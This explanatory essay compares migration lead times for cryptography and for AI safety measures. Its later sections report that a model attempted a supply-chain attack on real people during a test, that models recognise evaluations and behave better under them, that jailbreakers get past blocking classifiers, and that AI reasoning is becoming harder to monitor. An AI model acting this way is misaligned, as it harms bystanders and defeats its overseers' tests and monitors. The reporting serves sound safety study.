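SHA-1 is a hash function, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint that the sender then signs. In February 2005 a team led by the Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun showed that finding two files with the same fingerprint would take much less work than expected. A stronger successor, SHA-2, had been available since 2001. NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010, then let them continue until the end of 2013. The main browsers stopped accepting it in early 2017, just as researchers in Amsterdam and at Google produced the first two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

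Removing SHA-1 from web browsing took 12 years, all spent on deployment. Removing it from everything will take at least 25, since NIST plans to retire it completely only at the end of 2030. The rule containing that date was still a draft as of mid-2026, according to Encryption Consulting (2026).

The replacement of the cipher DES was faster but also late. The US government endorsed DES in 1977, researchers broke it repeatedly in the late 1990s, and NIST withdrew its approval in 2005, according to HS Today's *Federal Partnership for Interoperable Communications (FPIC) Releases the Transition to Advanced Encryption*. The withdrawal came seven years after a public attack in 1998, when a machine costing less than $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours.

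Both of these migrations replaced a single component with a similar one. The post-quantum migration affects more systems and changes more in each of them, but it began before anyone could carry out the attack.

### How the deadline moved closer

A presidential memorandum of 2022 set 2035 as the target for US federal systems. The estimated size of the machine needed to break RSA then fell sharply. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå had calculated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025 Gidney reduced this to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. The reduction, which shortened *Z*, came entirely from better algorithms and error correction rather than better hardware.

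Further estimates in 2026 also led Google, Cloudflare and other companies to move their own target to 2029, according to *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*. In June a presidential order brought forward the deadlines for the most important federal systems. The budget director set out the schedule two days later in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026).

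| Period | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | Find where they use vulnerable encryption, and plan |
| 2027–2028 | Run pilots and move some priority systems |
| 2028–2030 | Finish replacing key exchange in priority systems |
| 2031 | Finish replacing signatures in priority systems |
| By 2035 | Migrate the rest |

Britain similarly aims to replace the encryption in priority systems by 2031 and in all systems by 2035. NIST wrote in the final version of its plan, released in October 2026, that the American deadlines "leave little margin" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*, 2026).

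There may be no margin for long-lived secrets. Vought's memorandum warns that a code-breaking quantum computer may arrive in the coming decade. If one arrived at the end of 2036, it would expose any data that must stay secret for ten years and was recorded under the old encryption after the end of 2026. Finishing the replacement at the end of 2030 would leave four years of such data exposed, compared with nine if it finished at the end of 2035. On these assumptions, the faster schedule still fails Mosca's test, but it would protect five more years of such data.

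### What AI found in 2026

AI systems began to find weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, including in proposed replacements for current schemes. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering for a later standard. Anthropic's model found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but their safety margins shrank considerably.

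HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after Anthropic published the attack, though they had known about the attack since June. The security newsletter qtonicquantum points out that HAWK had been open to public attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery did no damage.

The next result concerned two schemes already in use, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which certain points are very hard to find. Their lattices are "structured", with repeating patterns that make keys smaller and calculations faster but might also help an attacker. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on results that an unreleased model had found. One gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows far more slowly with the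 size of the lattice than it does with earlier methods.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed the papers and found that, at the sizes the standards use, the new attack would take more computing power than known attacks, which are themselves impractical. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) gives the minimum number of quantum operations as a 302-digit number.

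An attack can be better in theory but worse in practice. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes 2^(*n*/4) steps on a lattice with *n* dimensions and the new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). At 1,024 dimensions, the most that ML-KEM uses, the old attack needs 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The new attack needs fewer steps only above about 9,000 dimensions.

The panel said improvements to the attack were to be expected. It still advised organisations to continue the migration, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended using the highest security level that each application can support. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones, which are slower to use. Three days later NIST (2026) announced that it remained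 confident in its standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reported that NIST also plans to retire the old methods sooner but had set no new dates.

By then, US officials were also worried about the old encryption. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, and called this a significant threat. The same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said in a joint statement that AI advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Steve Povolny, a security researcher quoted by ITPro, thinks one statement is about attacks today and the other is about recorded traffic that someone may decrypt later.

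Those discoveries are separate from the lattice papers and remain unpublished, so outsiders can't judge how serious they are. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a newsletter post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. If ordinary computers can break some of the old encryption, *Z* no longer depends only on progress in quantum hardware. Knodel (2026) was calmer, writing in *How to Respond Not if but When* that there was "plenty of time" to continue the migration and change course if necessary. That may be true of logins but is hard to defend for data that must stay secret for decades.

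### The risk of a weak replacement

An organisation that hurries may adopt a scheme that turns out to be weaker than the one it replaces. Two candidates in NIST's competition failed this way in 2022, under attacks that didn't need a quantum computer. In February Ward Beullens of IBM showed how to recover a secret key for the smallest version of the signature scheme Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. In July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the University of Leuven broke the smallest version of the key-exchange scheme SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

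Rainbow and SIKE had both seemed well tested. Rainbow dated from 2005 and was one of three finalists for signatures, and the method behind SIKE dated from 2011. If NIST had picked its winners in 2020, when it named the finalists, Rainbow might have become a standard. According to a 2023 count by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, attacks had shown that nearly half of the 69 schemes accepted into the competition were less secure than their designers claimed. The eight years therefore delayed the standards but also gave researchers time to rule out schemes that would have failed in use.

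Lattice schemes have survived much longer scrutiny than most, but there have been alarms. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a researcher in Shanghai, announced a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten them, and experts took eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024). A similar claim by Daniel Simon in July 2026 stood for about two weeks before other researchers countered it, according to the security company Keyfactor. In June 2026 Bernstein wrote on the cr.yp.to blog that no expert would now advocate relying on "ideal" lattices, a closely related structured kind. Bernstein helped design competing schemes, but the warning came five months before Anthropic's result.

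A hybrid combines an old key exchange with a new one, so an attacker has to break both. This makes it possible to adopt a new scheme early without relying on it alone. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in a hybrid on real web traffic. When SIKE was broken three years later, the elliptic-curve layer still protected the recorded traffic, as it would have without the experiment. Going by Patton and Schwabe's figures, adding an elliptic curve to ML-KEM makes the exchange less than 3% larger.

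Governments disagree about how long to keep hybrids. Moody and colleagues treat them as temporary, because they add complexity and require a second migration later to remove the old layer. Vought's memorandum calls them a "resource-intensive stopgap". Germany recommends them for lattice schemes, and France requires them. Bernstein argues in *Boring cryptography, and the opposite extreme* that dropping the old layer would be like "ripping out seatbelts".

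A hybrid of old and new encryption protects against a flaw in the new scheme only for as long as the old one holds. Once a quantum computer can break elliptic curves, only the new layer will protect traffic, including traffic recorded years before. The unpublished discoveries of 2026 could weaken the old layer even sooner.

A backup based on different mathematics would protect for longer. As with the wartime routes to bomb material, the alternatives must be able to fail for different reasons. ML-KEM and ML-DSA don't meet this condition because both use structured lattices. SLH-DSA is already an independent alternative for signatures, though the signatures it produces are much larger. For key exchange, NIST chose HQC as a backup in March 2025, but the standard was still unfinished in December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built*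 (2026). The review panel urged NIST to prioritise more schemes of different designs, even if they are less efficient.

Engineers can also make a mistake easier to correct. In an "agile" system, the choice of scheme sits in a settings file instead of the program, so an administrator can change it without waiting for new software. Vought's memorandum requires agencies to make their systems agile as they migrate. Without that agility, a flaw in ML-KEM would mean another slow replacement. Many applications and devices contain their own copies of the cryptography, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains, and an organisation would have to find and update each one separately.

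## How long AI safety measures have taken to reach use

AI companies have taken between a few months and about five years to put new safety techniques into use, much less time than the world needs to replace its encryption. These techniques make an AI system less likely to cause serious harm, or show whether it would. Most current ones apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains such a model to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. The resulting model can write and reason, but it will continue harmful text, such as a recipe for poison, as readily as harmless text. Developers therefore train it further, add filters and test it before release.

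The table gives dates for four techniques. A technique counts as "in use" once a leading developer applies it by default to a main model that customers can use. An auditing method counts once a developer reports its results in the safety assessment of such a model.

| Technique | First paper | In use | Interval | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback: people compare outputs, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer | June 2017 | January 2022 (OpenAI) | 4 years 7 months | Waiting for better language models, then engineering |
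| Training on written principles: an AI model judges outputs against a list of rules | December 2022 | March 2023 (Anthropic) | 3 months | Very little, because most of the work came before the paper |
| Blocking classifiers: a separate model reads conversations and stops dangerous answers | January 2025 | May 2025 (Anthropic) | 4 months | Engineering, mainly to reduce false alarms |
| Interpretability in audits: researchers examine the model's internal calculations | March 2020 | September 2025 (Anthropic) | 5 years 6 months | Research |

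The intervals depend on where one starts counting, as they do for energy technologies. Researchers were already training simple programs with human feedback in 2009, and counting from then would make the lead time for that technique 13 years. The two shortest intervals are short partly because companies developed the techniques privately and published them once they worked. The wartime technologies that Bento and Wilson studied had also undergone development before the count began.

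### What filled the intervals

Training on human feedback began with simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. A second program learned to give each clip a score, so that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

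where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance is 73%, and with three points more it is 95%. The robot then practised whatever earned high scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach it a backflip, which would have been hard to specify in a formula.

The researchers wanted to apply the method to language, but a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to expand with the language models of the time. They hoped to finish a better version in the first half of 2018, but it took until September 2019, partly because they had to build software for working with larger models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) needed only 5,000 comparisons to teach a model to continue a text in a chosen style. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly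 copied whole sentences, possibly because the people judging them relied on simple rules of thumb.

In 2020, OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside customers, who wanted it to follow instructions. The company offered a version trained on human feedback from January 2021 and made it the default a year later. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. The change was therefore good for both safety and profit, as it was when Northern Telecom saved money by giving up CFC-113. OpenAI warned that developers are less likely to adopt a technique if it has an "alignment tax", meaning that it makes a model worse at tasks people care about.

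Training on written principles spread faster because it reused most of the existing process for training on human comparisons. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) describes how the model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles. An AI model then chooses the less harmful of two answers, and these choices replace the human comparisons. The original paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), lists saving time among its aims, since developers no longer have to collect new human judgements whenever they change the rules. Anthropic could also use the method on its own model, Claude, without having to persuade anyone else to adopt it.

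Developers already had simple content filters, but attackers could get past most safeguards with a "jailbreak", a prompt that tricks a model into answering. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained stronger blocking classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an early version was hard to deploy because it needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

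In May 2025 Anthropic switched on a version of its filters that raised fewer false alarms, at first only to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not yet determined whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, was dangerous enough to need the protection. It wanted to have the filters ready before they became necessary and to gain experience in improving them. Starting early risked little waste, because the company could switch the filters off if the model turned out not to need them.

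Eight months later, Cunningham and colleagues had a more efficient design. It screens every conversation with a simple check on signals the model already produces while answering, and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of conversations. It used less than a fortieth of the compute needed to run one large classifier on everything. That large classifier used about 50% more compute than the first generation's design, so the new design needed roughly 27 times less than the first generation.

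Interpretability took longest because researchers had to invent the tools. In *Zoom In* (2020), a team from OpenAI argued that the connections between a network's artificial neurons contain algorithms people can understand. But a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) separates these mixed signals into "features" that are easier to interpret. Researchers then had to make the method work on much larger models. In 2025, Anthropic used such features to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release.

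### Why software spreads quickly

Once a safety technique works, deploying it takes little time. A developer changes a model or adds a filter on its own servers, and customers get the change with their next request. Developers replace their models every few months, so nobody has to wait for old equipment to wear out. Only a few companies make the leading models, so a few decisions reach most users, as with post-quantum encryption in web browsers. Repairs can also be quick. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a serious jailbreak.

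This speed depends on the developer keeping control of the model. If a company publishes a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, anyone can run a copy without the filters or retrain it to stop refusing, and later safety updates do not reach copies already downloaded. A measure adopted by one company also won't necessarily be adopted by the rest. Protection still varied between companies in late 2025, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

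### Security, hardware, staff and law

Thieves who copied a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced security measures designed to stop criminals and other non-state thieves. They include limits on how fast data can leave its network and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions. In a hypothetical case, copying a 2-terabyte model through a connection limited to 1 megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which would give security staff time to notice.

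A state's intelligence service can bribe or threaten employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and use software flaws that nobody else knows about. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand the most capable states. They judged that AI companies could not yet reach that level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. It requires isolated networks, specialised hardware and vetted staff, which a company can't add with a software update. Designing a secure data centre is also much easier than rebuilding an ordinary one to make it secure.

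Changes to chips take even longer. In March 2022, Nvidia announced the H100, its first AI chip designed to protect a model even from the computer's operator, but customers could not generally use that feature until 2024. The design work had started years before the announcement. Researchers have proposed further features, such as chips that report their location, to help governments enforce rules on AI.

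Stock turnover also matters for chips, but rapid growth makes it faster than for cars. Suppose a new feature takes three years to design and manufacture, every new chip then has it, and the world's AI computing capacity doubles each year. Half of all capacity has the feature one year after the first deliveries, and three quarters has it after two. A government that wanted three quarters of capacity to have the feature by the end of 2032 would therefore have to decide by the end of 2027, about five years ahead. Old chips would keep working, though, and people could seek them out to avoid the feature.

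Trained staff are scarce as well. A doctorate usually takes three to six years. Short programmes can bring a good engineer into safety research within months, but leading a project takes more experience. Britain founded its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, in November 2023. It could begin testing within months partly because it hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such hiring gives a government experienced staff but does not increase the total number of experienced researchers.

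Laws vary more than any other measure.

| Duty | Signed or in force | Duty applies | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish safety frameworks (California) | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| Ban on apps that make fake nude images (EU) | July 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |
| Large developers must have yearly independent audits (Illinois) | July 2026 | 2028 | about 18 months |
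| Duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants (EU) | August 2024 | December 2027 | 3 years 4 months |
| The same duties for AI built into regulated products (EU) | August 2024 | August 2028 | 4 years |

The Illinois dates come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the revised European ones from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). California could move quickly because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks. A ban on one kind of app also needs little preparation. Audits require independent people who understand the most advanced models, and few such people work outside the companies.

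The European duties for high-risk AI were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them largely because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years later. Since the proposal, AI companies have brought all four techniques in the first table into use.

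### "Anytime" mitigations

Google DeepMind has chosen its safety measures partly by lead time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan that covers only "anytime" mitigations, which a developer can add to its existing methods whenever they become necessary. One example is a monitor that checks what a model is doing. The plan leaves out foundational research, which may take many years to produce anything useful but could make AI much safer in the end.

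Shah and colleagues chose these measures because nobody knows how much time is left. They find it plausible that by 2030 an AI system will match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Many forecasts are later, and they change quickly. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and a survey a year later put the date at 2047.

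Suppose a foundational programme starts in 2025 and takes 12 years. Its results arrive in 2037, ten years before a danger that comes in 2047 but seven years after one that comes in 2030. A mitigation that takes one year to apply is in time for both. This is a good reason for every developer to have an anytime plan. It is a much weaker reason to neglect foundational research, which would still be ready in time if the later forecasts are right. Shah and colleagues leave such research out of their paper but do not dismiss it.

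Anytime mitigations have two further limits. They are quick to apply only if someone has already developed them, like CEPI's prototype vaccines, and they must suit the AI that is eventually built. Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep building AI in roughly the present way, and that its abilities will not jump suddenly without a matching increase in computing power and research. They expect that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a different kind of AI replaced today's.

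### Whether use has meant effect

A technique can be in use without greatly reducing the danger. AI safety techniques have almost no response lag. For example, a filter blocks answers as soon as it is switched on. But these techniques may work only partly, or stop working on a more capable model.

The evidence is best for blocking classifiers. Anthropic paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

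| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, which checks requests and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One large classifier that reads the whole conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious conversations to a large one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

Testers found 7 weaknesses in the two newer designs together, compared with about 15 expected at the first generation's rate. The difference is probably not due to chance, although the questions and rewards were not identical. Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours on the final design, and no attack produced full answers to all eight questions. Disguising a request also makes the model less useful to the attacker. Two such tricks reduced a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

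Determined experts can still get past the classifiers. Specialists working outside the reward programme broke the two-classifier design, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The AI Security Institute's testers have found a way around every system they tried, but the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The classifiers therefore probably greatly reduce one narrow danger, which is that people with little expertise will get help with such weapons from a well-guarded model.

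There is less encouraging evidence on whether training makes models behave well when they work on their own. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply-chain attack on real people unconnected with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In its written reasoning, the model often treated the targets as simulated without a valid argument for doing so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. By the time of the test, training on human feedback had been in use for more than four years, and training on written principles for three.

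Even good test results may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers examined this problem in their 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that outside evaluators had also noticed the model recognising tests and behaving unusually well in them. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to recognising a test. In one scenario, the model managed a mine that was polluting drinking water. Normally it identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. When researchers suppressed a feature for "fake or suspicious content", it kept production going while villagers fell ill.

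Suppressing features linked to recognising tests increased bad behaviour in some tests but not in others, and never clearly beyond the level of earlier Claude models. So recognising tests explained only part of the model's good behaviour. The researchers could not rule out that they had also suppressed something related to ethics.

Models have since come to recognise tests more often. Anthropic now has an investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its automated audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that recognising a test shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

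Early indicators also proved misleading in HIV research, but researchers could run a large trial and count infections. Waiting to count failures could be disastrous with an AI system that might do serious harm only in rare, high-stakes situations.

Better techniques may also merely keep up with more capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

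### Problems without an adequate technique

No technique can yet reliably show how a model will behave when it does not expect to be tested. More realistic tests would help, but a more capable model may recognise those too. Developers also lack a good way to tell when a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached a decision. This matters because companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

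Developers would also like to delete dangerous knowledge from a model entirely, so that a jailbreak could not reveal it. Shah and colleagues think this is not yet possible and might also remove too much useful knowledge. Interpretability researchers once hoped to list every feature in a model to guarantee that it would not, for example, deceive people. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* calls this "an ambitious dream", and the audits of 2025 and 2026 examined only selected features.

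The largest gap concerns AI systems much more capable than the people supervising them. Training on human feedback works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Shah and colleagues propose using AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and think this could work for systems moderately beyond human ability. They leave the risks of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to later research, so the lead time of measures against those risks is unknown.

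## Starting AI safety work early, late or in a crash programme

Developers can add a filter to an AI system within months, but nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or how long making it safe would take. Planners therefore can't subtract the lead time from the arrival date to find the latest date they could start. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord instead asked when an hour of work against an existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, is worth most.

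### Ord's reasons for waiting and for starting

Ord's main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then find that another danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers will also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

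Ord gave four considerations in favour of starting early. One is course setting, since the sooner people preparing for the wrong danger are corrected, the less effort they waste. Another is self-improvement, since a researcher who trains early has more years to use the training. Early work can also help the field grow, and Ord suggested that an hour spent recruiting people might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Finally, research with many steps that must be done in sequence has to start early, because extra workers can't make up for missing years.

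Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most. Scientific research can involve much longer chains of dependent steps. HIV researchers, for example, waited eleven years to learn whether an improved version of their one partly successful vaccine worked. Ord probably gave too little weight to serial depth as a reason for starting early.

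He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and do most of the specific research in the decades after that. He made an exception for a little early research, which could show whether a danger was real, win the respect of academics, and keep a young movement from becoming too abstract to attract anyone.

### How the forecasts changed

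In 2014, Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median was 2050.

By March 2026 he expected a much earlier date. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, he put his median for "transformative" AI at 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that was doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. The average forecast for human-level AI on the prediction site Metaculus also fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years.

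Events in 2026 brought many AGI forecasts forward again. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed them in July in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* His expected date had moved about a year closer. He thought AI could plausibly do all AI research without people by 2028, but might take until the mid-2030s. He quoted Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on human feedback, as saying that waits of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends".

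A rough calculation shows how much this matters for Ord's argument. Suppose that specific research loses value at a steady rate for each year it is done before the danger arrives, so that it is worth a tenth as much if done 26 years ahead, and that recruiting enlarges the workforce by 15% a year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives 10% to 25% a year for the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its people.

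| Years until transformative AI | Value of specific research now, compared with research at the end | Size of the workforce at the end, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| 26 (from 2014 to 2040) | 10% | 38 times |
| 12 (from 2026 to 2038) | 35% | 5 times |
| 5 | 64% | 2 times |

Both rates are guesses, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them. Recruiting was a much better use of time than specific research when there were 26 years to go. With 5 years left, recruiting has little time to produce results, and research done now is nearly as well aimed as research done later. Ord's reasoning supported patience in 2014, but in 2026 it supports much more direct work.

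### Early research against late research

Some researchers expect AI to become dangerous gradually, which would give people time to study the problem, but the research may take even longer. If dangerous AI takes *N* years to arrive and the safety research takes *N* + 1 years, the research comes too late, whether *N* is 2 or 20. Hiring thousands of people near the end doesn't help if their work has to wait for results that nobody has produced yet.

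Researchers also have to convince every developer who could build a dangerous system. Geologists took decades to accept plate tectonics, while mathematicians often accept a new proof within months. Findings about AI safety will probably spread quickly if anyone can check them, and slowly if they depend on judgement.

An early discovery could also change what companies build. A proof that the present kind of AI can't be made safe would be far more useful five years before the danger than one year before, because companies would have invested less in that design.

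One argument for starting later is that the best research may need the systems it studies. Researchers couldn't study how language models behave when they recognise a test until some models could recognise one. OpenAI's researchers tried to apply human feedback to language in 2017 and had to wait for better models. Some researchers think that most safety work done years ahead is worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to the danger, and Ord gives the same figure.

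Ideas with short lead times are a particularly poor reason to start early. Training language models on human preferences, for example, was a fairly obvious thing to try once the models were good enough to be useful. If nobody had thought of it in 2017, somebody probably would have a few years later, when it was first needed. Finding such an idea early gains little and may help companies build more powerful AI sooner.

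The arguments for starting early and for waiting mostly apply to different kinds of work. Research with many steps that each depend on the last should start early, while quick techniques can wait for the models they will protect. Interpretability took more than five years to become useful in safety audits, so it had to start early, and researchers could develop their first methods on the small networks of the time. Nobody can be sure beforehand which problems will need many such steps, so there is reason to start some work on each important problem early, even if most of the effort comes later.

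### Preparing for more than one date

Ord's main point in 2026 was that nobody should plan for a single date. His own 80% range for transformative AI was 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, had a wide range. He thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at almost every mental task, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then and a 10% chance that it would happen after 2050.

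The experts may still disagree when the AI arrives, so waiting for them to agree is not a sensible plan. Ord thinks governments should do more to prepare for an early date. He suspects people who already work on AI risk have the opposite problem, and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

His example is a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. In general, a project that takes *d* years keeps a share of its value equal to

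1 − (probability that the danger arrives within *d* years)

Someone who thinks a five-year project has a 60% chance of finishing too late would count only 40% of its value, so it would have to be at least 2.5 times as good as a project that pays off at once. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years, it remains the best about half the time after this adjustment. The adjustment treats a late project as worthless, which is too harsh for some kinds of work, such as training people who will still be useful afterwards.

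Forethought's researchers compared the impact of preparing for three worlds, in which AI does all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They concluded that people who already know the field can do most to prevent an AI takeover by preparing for the earliest dates, when few others will be ready. Donors can do more by preparing for dates around 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. The researchers also concluded that people who want to improve the world that follows, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, should think about dates more than ten years away.

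The numbers behind this are much weaker than the reasoning. Two researchers separately estimated how good the future would be if the world avoided a takeover, and their estimates were 29% and 54% higher for the 2035 case than for the 2027 case. By these figures, preparing for 2027 is the better choice only if it reduces the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as preparing for 2035 would. The researchers admitted that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their comparison also leaves out how likely each date is, which a planner has to add. But the distinction between people and money is convincing, and it matches the shortage of trained staff that held back COVID-19 vaccine production.

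### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI began something like a crash programme for the safety of superintelligence. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that nobody could yet control an AI much smarter than people, and that such AI might arrive within the decade. They set themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of alignment, which means making an AI system do what people intend. OpenAI promised the new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

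The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and run many copies to do the rest of the work. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), Leike called the promise the largest investment ever made in alignment, and probably more than everything humanity had spent on it before.

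The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the other members, about 25 people, to different work. Six people familiar with the team told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised computing power. Kahn (2024) also reports that managers routinely turned down its requests for more, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

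The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so that amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

Several sources said the shortage of computing power worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had lacked computing power from the beginning. After Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they would raise their safety work to match each new model. According to Kahn, they emphasised testing models under development much more than theories about future ones.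 OpenAI thus moved from early research towards late research.

Superalignment never received the resources meant for it, so it didn't test whether they would have worked. Its history does show how easily a company can abandon a crash safety programme. The Manhattan Project had government backing and first claim on scarce materials, whereas OpenAI's safety researchers had to compete for chips with the products that earned the company's money.

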